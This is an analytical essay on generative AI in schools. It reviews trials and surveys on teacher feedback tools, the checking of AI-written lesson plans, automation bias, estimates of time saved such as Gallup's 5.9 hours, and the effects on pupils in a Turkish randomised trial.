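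Ordinary classrooms are a harder test for automated feedback than online lessons, because thirty people share a room and often talk at once. *Automated Feedback Improves Teachers’ Questioning Quality in Brick-and-Mortar Classrooms* (Demszky, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 224 maths and science teachers in Utah, which found that feedback improved their questions. This is encouraging evidence that the method can work outside online teaching, although better questions are useful only if pupils learn more from them.

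#### Surveillance and silent pupils

A recording that helps a teacher reflect could also help a head teacher judge that teacher. The developers of M-Powering Teachers did not intend it for surveillance or evaluation, and one of them has compared it to a fitness tracker. But a school that holds the recordings could later use them in appraisals. Teachers would then have a reason to raise their scores by repeating whatever pupils say, and to avoid recording their most difficult class, where feedback might help most. A school could reduce this risk by letting teachers control their own recordings and ruling out their use in appraisals.

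The recordings also include pupils, who may mention private matters. The software in Wang and colleagues' trial removed names, but they acknowledge that phone numbers and personal stories could still have reached the company running the model.

Even a perfect transcript leaves out any pupil who says nothing all lesson, so a teacher could score well on uptake by talking to the same five confident children. The transcript also omits faces, gestures and work on the board. Tutor CoPilot similarly read the chat but not the whiteboard that the tutor and pupil shared. Poor sound in real classrooms adds to the problem, because the software has to work out who is speaking before it can tell whether the teacher built on a pupil's remark.

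### From one chat to a class of thirty

The tutoring results are weak evidence of how well these tools would work in a class of thirty. A tutor working by chat can spend a few seconds reading three suggestions and the pupil will hardly notice. Even then, tutors in an early test of Tutor CoPilot were frustrated when replies took more than 30 seconds. Today's models may answer faster, but a teacher would still have to look away from the class to read, and some pupils would take advantage.

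A teacher also has to decide whether a mistake is worth discussing with the whole class. The question about tenths might help the pupil who made the mistake but bore twenty others. A tutor with one pupil does not face that choice, and Tutor CoPilot's suggestions would not help with it.

One tutor in the Eedi trial liked to greet pupils she had helped before, but LearnLM could not do this because it had no record of earlier sessions. A class teacher may have taught the same children for months, and is likely to gain less from suggestions made without that history than a tutor who has just met the pupil.

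The tutoring results probably apply best to teaching assistants who work with one or two pupils at a time. Tutor CoPilot offered help with a particular mistake and left the choice to the tutor, which may be why it raised weaker tutors' results, whereas general planning tools may harm weaker teachers' classes. A teaching assistant could use such help in much the same way if someone typed in the mistake or the software could detect it from speech.

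The trials in Sierra Leone and Utah are better guides for whole classes, because neither required teachers to read suggestions while speaking to the class. In Sierra Leone, pupils used the model while the teacher walked round, and in Utah, teachers received feedback after the lesson.

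## Checking and correcting what the model produces

Every minute a teacher spends checking a draft comes out of the net time saving:

*net time saving = time without AI − (prompting + checking + correcting)*

### Two worksheets

Suppose a maths teacher needs a worksheet on adding fractions, a topic they have taught for years. They are also covering for a physics colleague and need a worksheet on electric circuits. The minutes in this table are illustrative:

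| | Fractions | Circuits, proper check | Circuits, quick look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time without AI | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Prompting | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Checking | 6 | 50 | 5 |
| Correcting | 5 | 12 | 1 |
| **Net time saving** | **15** | **9** | **65** |

Without AI, the circuits worksheet takes the teacher 75 minutes, including 45 minutes reading the textbook first. The model can write the questions, but the teacher still needs to do that reading to judge them, so using the model saves only 9 minutes if the teacher checks the questions properly. A quick look would catch a spelling mistake but might miss a question that wrongly implies a bulb uses up the current. A planning diary would therefore show the largest time saving for the worksheet that nobody checked properly.

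*Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (Farooq, Khan and Raza, 2026) reports interviews with 13 teachers in Punjab, Pakistan. One had used AI to prepare an unfamiliar topic for the IGCSE, an international school exam. Two attempts to teach it failed, and the lesson worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. This teacher now reads the textbook first and uses AI once the topic makes sense, which is sensible but gives up much of the time AI could save.

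Mishra (2025), in *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools*, argues that experts quietly repair what the model gets wrong, while "novices often don't even recognize that something is broken". Teachers who were less sure of their subject, and who gained most in the English planning trials, may often be in the same position as these novices. Mishra does not measure this difference, but researchers could do so by planting errors in drafts and counting how many new and experienced teachers find.

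### What teachers repair

Teachers correct more than factual errors. Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson (2025), in *When the prompting stops*, interviewed 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia about what they did with AI output. All had used the tools before and felt confident with them, so a lack of prompting skill is unlikely to explain most of the corrections.

In *Teachers spend 'ironic' amount of time re-working AI material*, Duggan describes a legal studies teacher in the Australian state of Victoria who found that the model wrote questions with instruction words the exam never uses. The model also departed from the course's own definition of the principles of justice. Other teachers complained about the style, which one said "sounded like spam", and further prompting tended to make it blander. Much of the work was predicting how a task would go with a particular class and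 changing it accordingly.

Many of the teachers saw the irony of spending time correcting the output of a tool that was supposed to save them time, and some joked about being control freaks. But the teachers were also suspicious of colleagues who claimed to use AI output unedited. The researchers sensed a serious wish to do the job well behind the jokes.

Selwyn and colleagues conclude that teachers' hidden work helps create an "illusion of automation", and that claims about saving labour need challenging. Their interviews are good evidence that this work exists, but they do not show how long it takes. Teachers in the English trials were asked to record all their preparation time in diaries, which should have included repairs, and they still reported a saving. On average, then, repairs don't seem to cancel out the saving, at least when teachers choose which lessons to use AI for.

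*Fixing teachers' problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026), a follow-up based on the Swedish interviews, argues that the knowledge behind these repairs cannot be codified or reduced to training data. This is convincing for a teacher's sense that a class will be too restless for a debate on Friday afternoon, but less so for the instruction words in the Victorian exam, which a teacher could paste into a prompt. However, the legal studies teacher said that trying to teach the model the course had not worked.

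In the Pakistani interviews, teachers were most willing to hand over work when they had something to check it against, such as a textbook or a mark scheme. Nine of the 13 accepted AI drafts of lesson plans or more substantial help with them, but none accepted an AI draft of the learning objectives, which they used to judge the rest of the plan. One computer science teacher used AI to generate a 12-question test paper and found that only three or four questions matched the textbook. He still uses AI for test papers, but checks them against the book.

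### Audits of AI-written lesson plans

Some weaknesses are harder to spot than an off-topic question. In *Civic Education in the Age of AI*, Trust, Maloy and colleagues (2025) looked at what AI-written lesson plans ask pupils to do. In August 2024 they asked ChatGPT (running GPT-4o), Gemini 1.5 Flash and Microsoft's Copilot for lessons on Massachusetts's 53 eighth-grade civics standards (ages 13 to 14). The resulting 310 plans contained 2,230 activities.

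The researchers sorted the activities using Bloom's taxonomy, a common scale of thinking skills from recalling facts to creating something new. Two of the researchers coded every plan, and the other two checked the codes.

| Level | Example from the plans | Share of activities |
|---|---|---|
| Remember | Say what you already know about elections | 45% |
| Understand | Write a short reflection on checks and balances | 21% |
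| Apply | Act out a protest in roles the teacher assigns | 24% |
| Analyse, evaluate or create | Judge how far Native Americans influenced the US government, using original documents | 10% |

Only the last group counts as higher-order thinking. About a third of those activities were homework or optional extensions, which left fewer than one for every two lessons. The researchers coded each activity by what pupils would do, but a teacher skimming the plans could easily miss how few there were, because the plans often used the word "analyze" when pupils only had to explain something.

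Asking for a "highly interactive" lesson made little difference. In Gemini's plans, the share of recall activities fell from 61% to 43%, but the share of higher-order activities did not rise. A teacher could ask for more demanding activities in a second or third message, but only two of the ten local history teachers the researchers informally surveyed said they would send a follow-up. In a trial in Turkey, the median conversation had just two prompts.

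The audit did not compare these plans with ones that teachers wrote themselves. Lessons need some recall, and Trust and colleagues cite earlier research in which first-year teachers often set objectives at the lowest level of the same scale. A new teacher may therefore lose little by accepting such a plan, but an experienced teacher who would have had students argue about the documents loses more.

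#### Newer models

The models in the civics audit are now old. Later audits find some of the same weaknesses, though each covers different work. Tan, Nam and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They first removed anything inaccurate, unsolvable or off topic, then compared the models' maths problems with 1,477 from a well-regarded American curriculum, and the models' essay feedback with 3,021 comments by 61 experienced teachers.

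The remaining AI material was still much more repetitive than the human material. The maths problems focused more on calculation, and fewer required pupils to explain a mistake or match an equation to a graph, for example. In the essay feedback, 73% of the models' comments were requests for a mechanical fix, compared with 48% of the teachers'. When the researchers asked the models for varied responses, the wording changed more than the kind of work. A teacher could therefore check every question on a worksheet, find nothing wrong, and still give the class a narrower set of problems than a good textbook would. However, the maths problems were compared with a professionally designed curriculum, a high standard that a teacher writing a worksheet late at night might not meet either.

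There is less evidence on complete lesson plans from newer models. *An Evaluation of the Pedagogical Soundness and Usability of AI-Generated Lesson Plans* (Liu, 2025) found that the objectives in 15 physics plans clustered at the two lowest levels of Bloom's taxonomy. All 15 plans covered the same topic, and software scored them. Liu dates the plans to June 2025, before two of the models named in the paper, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were released, so it is unclear which models wrote them.

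### Automation bias

Companies and ministries often answer worries about AI errors by promising to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a person approves the output before anyone uses it. This protects pupils only if the person has the time to check, the knowledge to spot a problem and a reason to disagree.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it properly. It can make people miss a problem that the system fails to point out, or follow wrong advice. A teacher might not notice that a lesson plan leaves out a common misconception, or might mark pupils down because of a faulty answer key.

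The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. Some teachers have less time for that effort than others. A government-school teacher in the Punjab study had classes of 50 to 70 pupils, and described colleagues missing a month of lessons because of duties such as polio campaigns and elections. The teacher expected these colleagues to return to such a backlog that they would stop considering whether AI was doing harm. Private-school teachers in the study had smaller classes and usually more training or better planning tools.

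In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), Chen, Li and colleagues asked 47 trained tutors and 48 members of the public to judge whether a tutor's praise for a pupil was effective. The researchers deliberately made the AI's advice wrong in four of every 20 cases. In those cases, tutors made the wrong judgement 52% of the time without advice and 66% with it. The figures for the public were 54% and 76%. Training seems to have given the tutors some protection, but bad advice still misled them.

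When the AI also gave written reasons, the tutors' error rate on those cases was 75%, and each judgement took them about 10 seconds instead of 6. A fluent explanation can give a teacher a reason to agree with a mistake. Teachers also need a motive to look for mistakes. The computer science teacher in Punjab has a strong motive because his pupils' exams follow the textbook, while a teacher who writes a plan only because an administrator requires it has a much weaker one.

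Teachers and tutors also sometimes reject correct advice from AI. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a paper on AI in pathology, cites a study in which teachers were reluctant to accept AI advice that contradicted their beliefs about their own pupils. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, tutors with AI help were right only 70% to 73% of the time, compared with 80% for the AI alone, because they rejected so much correct advice.

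That result may not apply fully to class teachers. The tutors had an average age of 22 and were applying a training guide to short messages about pupils they did not know, whereas a class teacher reading a worksheet knows things the model does not. But the experiment shows that a person's approval adds little unless they know something relevant that the model has missed.

### The checking dilemma

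Checking drafts carefully takes time, so teachers who skip it appear to save more. If planning time falls by an hour a week, a head teacher cannot tell from that figure whether the drafts have improved or the teachers have stopped reading them. The blind quality panels in the English trials were a partial safeguard against mistaking skipped checks for better drafts.

As models improve, checking becomes less rewarding. If one worksheet in ten contains an error and each check takes six minutes, a teacher who catches every error finds about one an hour. If the rate falls to one in a hundred, finding one takes about ten hours. Most people would stop well before then. Stopping may be reasonable for a quiz, where a wrong answer confuses the class for a few minutes, but not for a legal plan that determines what help a disabled pupil gets.

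### Can better tools reduce the checking?

Supporters of the proposal can reply that better models and tools built around a curriculum will leave teachers with less to check, which is plausible for factual errors. Miller reports in *History with HAL 9000* that even in the trial with the now-obsolete ChatGPT 3.5, the panel questioned the science in only three cases, and the researchers found no inaccuracies in the ChatGPT transcripts for any of them.

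Accuracy still depends on the model. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI and human tutoring for the GRE, an American exam for entry to graduate courses. Students disputed about 11% of the answers that GPT-5.4 mini gave to quantitative practice questions it had written. Some of the students were no doubt wrong, but someone has to settle each dispute.

*TeachMateGPT* (2026) describes a system for eighth-grade science in Bangla that searches the official textbooks before writing a question. The system writes nothing if it finds too little evidence, and it shows the teacher where the material came from. Such a tool might have spared the teacher in Punjab most of his eight or nine unusable questions. Checking a question against a passage on the same screen is also quicker than finding the passage in a book. Farooq and colleagues recommend a similar design, in which the tool first prompts for the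 relevant standard and then displays it beside the output.

Labelling a tool as made for education guarantees much less. *Baseline Performance of AI Tools in Classifying Cognitive Demand of Mathematical Tasks* (Fox, Robles and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI tools on 12 maths tasks, asking what kind of thinking each task required. The five education tools chose the right one of four categories 63% of the time, and the six general ones 61%. Both kinds could usually tell demanding tasks from undemanding ones, with six errors in 133 attempts. A teacher could therefore ask a model whether a worksheet is too easy, but should not rely on its finer judgements. Wespieser reports that most teachers in England who use AI still rely mainly on general chatbots.

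None of these studies measured how much checking time a better tool saves. Sharing the checking may save more. If 100 teachers each spend 15 minutes checking the same plan, they spend 25 hours in total, while one expert could do a better job in two hours. The curators of Shiksha Copilot in India do something like this, and so does a coordinator at a school in the Punjab study, who reviews her colleagues' AI-assisted work.

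Each teacher would still have to adapt the shared plan to their class, and reading it closely is part of preparing to teach it. Miller, who directs a research school in Bradford, asks whether a teacher who let ChatGPT write a quiz would be ready to respond to pupils' answers. Even a quiz with no errors could leave that teacher unprepared.

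## Where the saved time goes

A teacher who saves an hour on worksheets can spend it with pupils, do other school work or go home earlier. Supporters of AI in schools often assume that pupils get the hour. Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, says AI is attractive partly because a lighter workload would let teachers spend more of their effort directly with pupils. *How Hands-On Training Unlocks the True Value of AI in Schools* (Bagge, 2025) equates a possible saving of up to 109 hours a year with a 16% increase in "teacher-pupil time", which is correct only if teachers spend every saved hour with pupils.

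### How Gallup reached 5.9 hours a week

The best-known estimate of the time AI saves comes from Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), a survey of 2,232 American public school teachers in March and April 2025. The 32% who used AI at least weekly estimated that it saved them an average of 5.9 hours a week. Another 28% used AI less often, and 40% did not use it at all.

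In the method appendix, the polling company Gallup describes how it calculated the figure:

1. Teachers who had used AI that school year said how often they used it for each of nine tasks.
2. For every task they used it for at least monthly, they said whether AI saved time, took more time or made no difference.
3. If AI changed the time, they estimated by how many hours a week, to the nearest half hour.
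4. Gallup trimmed the most extreme answers for each task, at the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles.
5. It then added up six tasks: making worksheets, making tests, adapting materials, marking and feedback, analysing results, and administration. It left out the other three, including general lesson preparation, to avoid counting the same work twice.

Nobody timed any work, so for each task teachers had to compare their actual week with an imaginary one in which they did the same work without AI. That imaginary week may have included work some of them would never have done without AI, such as turning lessons into podcasts, as one teacher in Northern Ireland did.

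Rounding may also push the total up. Suppose AI saves a teacher ten minutes a week on each of the six tasks, or an hour altogether. The smallest answer above zero is half an hour, and a teacher who has just said that AI saves time on a task may be reluctant to enter zero. Entering half an hour for each task would bring the total to three hours. Trimming doesn't correct this, because it removes only extreme answers, such as savings larger than the teacher's whole working week.

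Gallup calls the total a net saving because it subtracted the time lost on tasks that AI made slower. It did not ask separately about time spent prompting, checking and correcting. Teachers may have allowed for this time in their estimates, or they may have remembered how fast the draft appeared and forgotten how long they spent fixing it.

According to the OECD's international figures, planning, marking and administration take 29% of teachers' working time, or 14.5 hours of a 50-hour week. The average weekly AI user would have to cut that work by about 40% to save 5.9 hours. Some heavy users may manage this, but it is harder to believe as an average for a group that includes teachers who use AI for a single task once a week.

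The figure for weekly users is also a poor guide to what other teachers would save, because teachers who find that AI saves them little time have less reason to keep using it. EdSurge's *Teachers Try to Take Time Back Using AI Tools* (2025) reports educators' hopes that similar savings for all teachers could reduce turnover and help close achievement gaps, but the survey cannot support such a forecast.

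### From hours to "six weeks a year"

Gallup's report presents the saving as six weeks per school year. It multiplies 5.9 hours by the 37.4 weeks in the average teacher's contract, which gives 220.66 hours, and then divides by a contracted week of 37.5 hours:

*5.9 × 37.4 ÷ 37.5 = 5.9 weeks*

The same report gives teachers' average working week as 50 hours, so the 220.66 hours saved equal 4.4 weeks. Illingworth (2026), in *The Hour AI Gave Back, and Who Took It*, makes the same objection and puts the result at about four and a half weeks. Teachers do a good deal of their planning and marking outside contracted hours, so time saved there does not give the school six extra weeks of teaching, though Gallup could defend using the contracted week because that is what a school pays for. The choice of week only changes how large the same number of hours sounds.

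The average saving across all teachers, including those who do not use AI, is much smaller. It is 2.3 hours a week in schools with an AI policy and 1.7 hours in schools without one, where most teachers worked.

Other surveys found smaller savings than Gallup did. Most AI users in an NPR/Ipsos poll of 545 American teachers said it saved them time, but 63% put the saving at two hours a week or less, according to Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026). In a June 2026 YouGov survey of 1,033 UK teachers, 20% of those who used AI daily or weekly said they saved one hour a week, 19% said two hours, and only 7% said more than five, according to Kenney's *AI use ‘cuts teacher workload but not hours worked’, study suggests*.

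The two English planning trials, which used diaries and comparison groups, are the best check on these estimates. The ChatGPT trial found a saving of 25 minutes a week, but it covered only about five hours of teaching. The average teacher in England teaches 21.9 hours a week, so the saving would be about 1.8 hours if every lesson gained as much. The Aila trial covered all subjects, so its saving of 49 minutes needs no such adjustment. Before that trial reported, the Research Schools Network had cited a promised saving of three to four hours.

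| Estimate | Whose time | Saving per week |
|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | US teachers who use AI weekly | 5.9 hours |
| Gallup, 2025 | All US teachers | 1.7 to 2.3 hours |
| NPR/Ipsos, 2026 | US teachers who use AI | 2 hours or less for 63% |
| YouGov, 2026 | UK teachers who use AI daily or weekly | 1 or 2 hours for 39% |
| ChatGPT trial, scaled up | Science teachers in England | 1.8 hours |
| Aila trial | Primary teachers in England | 49 minutes |

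The trials are best compared with Gallup's average for all teachers, because they also counted people who had the tool but barely used it. The scaled-up ChatGPT result is close to that average, but the agreement may be partly luck, because the trials measured only planning, while Gallup's six tasks include marking and administration. One or two hours a week seems a reasonable estimate for a typical regular user, and a minority probably save much more.

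### Less work, the same hours

YouGov also asked about total working hours. Bett, an education technology exhibition, commissioned the poll and published it in August 2026 as Bett's *The state of AI in education 2026* (2026), in partnership with the computer maker Lenovo. Both make money from schools' spending on technology, so they had no obvious reason to play down the benefits of AI. The teachers who used AI answered as follows:

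| | Less | The same | More |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | 51% | 40% | 9% |
| Hours worked | 35% | 55% | 4% |

Since about 80% of the teachers used AI, roughly 28% of all UK teachers would say that they work fewer hours because of it.

Duncan Verry, a director at Bett, told Government Technology, "The time comes back and something else fills it." This may be true of many teachers, but it does not describe all of the 55% who work the same hours. Nearly half of users said that AI had not reduced their workload, and it may not have freed any time for some of them. Illingworth points out that the published results don't include the hours teachers worked before AI or a question about where the saved time went. At least 16% of users (51% minus 35%) felt that their workload was lighter but did not work fewer hours.

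A second survey, published two months later, seems more encouraging. Gallup and the Walton Family Foundation, an American charity that funds school programmes, questioned 1,952 educators in July and August 2026. *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* (Brenan, 2026) reports that 59% had used AI in the previous school year, and that 64% of those users said it gave them more time for what matters most to them at work. *Teachers Using AI Got Time Back. Now Protect It* (Utecht, 2026) breaks down the users' answers: 13% had a lot more time for these things, 51% had somewhat more, 29% noticed no effect and 7% lost time. The users who gained time make up about 38% of all the educators surveyed.

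The British and American results do not contradict each other, even apart from the difference in country. Gallup asked how teachers divide their time, and YouGov asked how much time they work in total. Imagine four teachers who each save two hours a week:

| What the teacher does with two hours | Lighter workload? | Fewer hours? | More time for what matters most? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes home earlier | Yes | Yes | No |
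| Helps pupils at lunchtime | Perhaps | No | Yes |
| Makes three versions of each worksheet | Perhaps | No | Yes, if the teacher values this |
| Fills in a new weekly report | No | No | No |

All four would tell a pollster that AI saves them two hours. Only the second spends more time with pupils.

The Gallup question gave working with pupils as an example of what matters most, but teachers could decide what to count. Many probably thought of pupils, since 85% in the same survey said that helping a student through something difficult made them feel they mattered a great deal, while 9% said this of paperwork. But a teacher who spent longer on a lesson they cared about could give the same answer as one who spent longer with a struggling child. The 64% is therefore good evidence that many users find their work more worthwhile, but weaker evidence that they spend more time with pupils.

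### More work for mother

Household appliances are a well-known precedent for machines that save labour without shortening the working week. *More Work for Mother* (1983), by the historian Ruth Schwartz Cowan, describes how washing machines, vacuum cleaners, and gas and electric cookers took much of the hard physical labour out of American housework. Yet the sociologist Joann Vanek found that full-time housewives did about 52 hours of housework a week in the mid-1920s and about 55 in the 1960s.

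Cowan gives several reasons. As washing became easier, families expected clean clothes more often. The housewife also took over work that other people had done. Some families had paid a laundress or used a commercial laundry, and the washing machine brought that job back into the home. Shops had delivered groceries, but once families had cars, the housewife drove to the shop and drove the children around as well. Some inventions had mainly saved other people's labour. A better stove reduced the wood that men and boys had to cut, but someone still had to cook, and meals became more elaborate.

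Teachers face similar pressures. A teacher who can adapt a text in two minutes may start making three versions of every worksheet, and colleagues or parents may come to expect it. One teacher told Gallup that the hours saved with AI go into making lessons "more engaging and better aligned with standards". A school can also add duties, such as Utecht's examples of a new initiative, another data meeting and one more form. Work can also move to teachers from other staff, for instance if the school office stops translating letters home because any teacher can now do it with a chatbot. The education scholar Michael Apple called packing more work into the same hours "intensification".

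Illingworth compares this to Parkinson's law, the 1955 observation that work expands to fill the time available. C. Northcote Parkinson noted that the number of British Admiralty officials grew from 2,000 to 3,569 between 1914 and 1928, while the number of large warships in commission fell from 62 to 20. Illingworth acknowledges that Parkinson's essay was satire and that he chose his own figures. Cowan's history is more useful here because it identifies which jobs changed and who ended up doing them.

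Higher standards can be worth the extra work. Cowan recognised that families became cleaner, healthier and better fed. Similarly, pupils may gain from a worksheet they can read, even if their teacher works as long as before. According to Gallup, teachers spend saved time on more nuanced feedback, individualised lessons, emails to parents and getting home at a more reasonable hour. Illingworth objects that the first three are more work. They are, but feedback and individualised lessons are done for the pupils. Some of the saved time may therefore benefit pupils through written feedback and materials, without giving them more time with their teacher.

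The comparison with housework also has limits, because most teachers in Britain and the United States have a contract that sets their hours, a union to defend those hours, or both, and housewives had neither. This kind of protection seems to matter. In Vanek's figures, women with paid jobs did about half as much housework as full-time housewives, partly because their jobs took up fixed hours. A teacher's saved hour is probably also safest when it is already set aside, for example by a regular session with four pupils or a rule that nobody sends work messages after six.

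### Sunday's hour and Monday's timetable

Even if a school adds no duties and a teacher's standards stay the same, the saved hour may not come when the teacher can use it. An hour-long class on Tuesday morning still lasts an hour if its worksheet took less time to make. Head teachers in England and Wales can require a full-time teacher to be available for up to 1,265 hours a year. Illingworth notes that neither that limit nor the meetings and duties counted within it shrink when a task gets quicker.

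Teachers do much of their planning when no pupils are around. A primary teacher who saves 49 minutes on a Sunday evening, the average weekly saving in the Aila trial, still teaches for most of Monday and cannot add those minutes to a maths lesson. Even if the time could be divided among 30 pupils, each would get less than 100 seconds.

The teacher could use the time better by running two short lunchtime sessions for a few pupils who are stuck on fractions. But this means giving up a break on Monday in return for a free evening on Sunday, and many tired teachers would reasonably refuse. The pupils also need lunch, and some have clubs.

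Time saved during the school day is easier to give to pupils. A secondary teacher who finishes marking halfway through a free period could see a pupil, if the pupil is not in a lesson. A school could arrange this, for example by timetabling a support session when both are available and cutting another duty to make room for it. In the Sierra Leone trial, where pupils used Gemini in class, the teacher could help one pair while the others worked, so there was no saved time to move from one day to another.

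Many surveys leave out when teachers save the time, though this may matter as much as how much they save. Half an hour saved in school on a Wednesday could be worth more to pupils than two hours saved on a Sunday, though the Sunday hours are probably worth more to the teacher's family.

### Essay marking in Brazil

The most direct test of whether teachers spend the time they save on individual pupils predates today's language models. *Artificial Intelligence, Teacher Tasks and Individualized Pedagogy*, by the economists Bruno Ferman, Lycia Lima and Flavio Riva, reports their 2019 randomised trial in 178 state schools in Espírito Santo, Brazil. The trial included about 19,000 pupils in their last year of secondary school who were preparing for the essay in ENEM, the national exam that Brazilian universities use for admissions.

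Ferman, Lima and Riva randomly assigned schools to three groups:

- **AI only.** Pupils wrote practice essays on an online platform, which returned a score and comments straight away.
- **AI with human graders.** Pupils used a similar platform, but people hired for the purpose also marked the essays and added comments.
- **Comparison.** Teachers prepared pupils for the essay in their usual way.

Both versions raised scores on the real exam essay by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil to about the 54th percentile. The human graders made pupils think more highly of the feedback but did not raise scores further.

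In both groups with the platform, pupils wrote more practice essays than those in the comparison group, received feedback on more of them and had more individual discussions with their teachers about their writing. Ferman, Lima and Riva conclude that teachers' work shifted from routine marking towards tasks that the software did badly, as supporters of the proposal say it should.

Some of the conditions behind this result may not carry over to other uses of AI. All the pupils were working towards the same essay, with published marking criteria, so everyone knew what to practise. The AI-only version returned a score immediately, which gave the teacher and pupil something to discuss while the essay was still fresh, whereas drafting a lesson plan at home doesn't prompt that kind of discussion.

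Besides saving time, the platform increased the number of essays, which gave teachers more to talk about. Part of the extra discussion may have come from this rather than from the time saved on marking. The trial also cannot separate the effect of the conversations on exam scores from the effects of extra practice and automatic comments. The total gain in scores was small, whether or not the conversations contributed to it.

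A current language model can comment on an argument in far more detail than a marking system from 2019. That might free more of the teacher's time, but it might also make pupils and schools less likely to ask for the teacher's comments, since in Brazil the discussions partly made up for what the software could not do. Repeating the trial with a current model would show which effect is larger, especially if teachers kept diaries of how they used the saved time.

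### Rest and retention

Many teachers would say that saved time is worthwhile even if it does not reach pupils. Teachers who work 50 hours a week on a 40-hour contract give their schools ten extra hours, and they need no further justification for taking back two. Working fewer extra hours is a benefit, and for a union it may be the main one. One teacher told Gallup that AI "allows me to get my work done during my contracted time".

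Rest could also help pupils indirectly. A well-rested teacher may be more patient with repeated questions, and one who stays in the job spares a class a series of temporary replacements. Retention is therefore the best argument for letting teachers keep the saved time.

The evidence for it is indirect. In Walton Family Foundation and Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2026), a later report in the same series, teachers who faced realistic expectations at work were less burned out and more likely to stay in the profession. In Walton Family Foundation's *Teachers Are Asking for Clearer Expectations and Stronger Support* (2026), 77% of teachers who faced unrealistic expectations reported frequent burnout. Both findings are correlations, and neither is about AI. A burned-out teacher may judge the same expectations more harshly, and a school that sets realistic expectations may be better run in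 other ways.

The results by age offer a little more support. In the YouGov poll, 41% of AI users under 35 said that they worked fewer hours because of AI, compared with 26% of those over 55. In the Aila trial, younger teachers also gained more time if they were new to the profession. Many countries are anxious to keep their newer teachers, and the time savings seem to be reaching some of them. But teachers who say they work fewer hours may still resign. The two English trials lasted ten weeks each, which is too short to find out whether anyone stayed because of the tool.

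AI could even make retention worse if schools fill the saved time with more work. Utecht argues that teachers who do not feel valued notice when someone takes back their saved time. In the October 2026 survey, only 35% of educators said they mattered a great deal at their school. Among those who felt they mattered little or not at all, 68% reported frequent burnout, according to Walton Family Foundation's *Teachers*. A head teacher who introduces AI to reduce workload and then adds a fortnightly report may leave staff more resentful than they would have been without the software.

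Illingworth suggests that teachers spend five minutes a day for two weeks recording how much time AI saved and what they did with that time. The Department for Education already asks thousands of teachers how many hours they worked in their last full week. If it also asked how they used AI, and followed the same teachers for several years, it could see whether their hours fall after they start using AI. It would still need a trial to be sure that AI was the reason.

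## What changes for pupils

A teacher's use of AI can affect pupils even if the teacher spends none of the saved time on them, because it may change the explanations, worksheets and homework they receive. In the English planning trials, other teachers rated the materials, but their ratings are a poor guide to how a class responds. The most direct evidence comes from a randomised trial in Turkey, where pupils were slightly less motivated when their teachers had an AI tool.

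### The Turkish trial

*Generative AI Can Harm Teaching* (Sungu, Lira and Duckworth, June 2026) reports on a ten-week experiment in spring 2025 at 14 middle and high schools in one private chain. The analysis covers 193 teachers and 2,816 pupils in grades 5 to 12 (roughly ages 10 to 18).

The tool ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could draw on materials from Turkey's national curriculum. *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, an Australian commentary on the trial, lists the tool's ready-made settings, which included planning, homework, exams, common misconceptions, feedback and adapting work for different pupils. Teachers had an hour of training.

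The researchers randomly assigned 85 whole subject departments to three groups, since colleagues often share materials. The first group carried on as usual and could use any other AI they liked. The second received the tool, and the third also received weekly emails that showed teachers how much they had used it and encouraged them to continue.

Pupils then rated their confidence and how enjoyable, interesting and important they found their courses. The ratings of the courses together measure intrinsic motivation, or wanting to learn something for its own sake. Pupils also took standardised exams administered by outsiders, so differences in how strictly teachers mark cannot explain the exam results.

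| Outcome | Which pupils | Effect of the tool | New place of a pupil who was 50th out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | All | −0.11 SD | 54th |
| Confidence | All | A fall, but statistically less certain | |
| Exam results | All | No statistically significant change | |
| Exam results | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.129 SD | 55th |
| Confidence | Those with lower-performing teachers | −0.183 SD | 57th |

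These effects are small for any one child. If someone picked a pupil at random from each group, the one whose teacher did not have the tool would be more motivated about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if the tool had no effect. But the losses are similar in size to the benefits found in other trials. The Brazilian essay platform, for example, raised scores by about 0.09 SD.

### Which teachers counted as lower-performing

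The researchers compared teachers within each department by the marks their pupils had earned before the trial, and classed those below the median as lower-performing. Comparing within departments prevents a physics teacher from looking weak merely because physics exams are hard.

This method does not fully separate the teacher's effect from that of the class. If a maths department gives one teacher most of the pupils who struggle, that teacher may count as lower-performing even if the lessons are good. The harm may therefore have fallen on pupils who were already behind, regardless of who taught them.

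Kirschner reports in *Efficient ≠ Good* that pupils of the other teachers suffered no statistically reliable harm and may have gained a little. However, the average exam result does not rule out harm to some pupils. If half the pupils lost 0.129 SD and the other half were unaffected, the average loss would be about 0.06 SD, which a trial of this size might well miss.

In the English planning trials, teachers who were less sure of their subject saved the most time. In that sense, AI may help weaker teachers most, as many people hope. But these teachers probably overlap with those whose pupils have low marks, so some of the teachers who save the most time may be the ones whose pupils lose out.

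Kirschner worries about poorer pupils in particular, because they more often have less effective teachers and less help at home to make up for a bad lesson. The Turkish trial cannot test this, since it took place in private schools and did not measure family income.

### What teachers used the tool for

The teachers used the tool to produce materials such as lecture notes, homework, exams and syllabuses in 66% of their conversations. Only 16% were about instructional support, such as correcting a misconception or adapting work for particular pupils, although the tool had settings for both. The median conversation contained two prompts, perhaps a request for ten exercises and another to make them easier.

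Sungu and colleagues take the short conversations as a sign that teachers mostly accepted what the tool gave them. That is plausible, but the logs do not record what teachers did after copying the text into their own documents, which is when the Swedish and Australian teachers interviewed by Selwyn and colleagues did much of their repair work.

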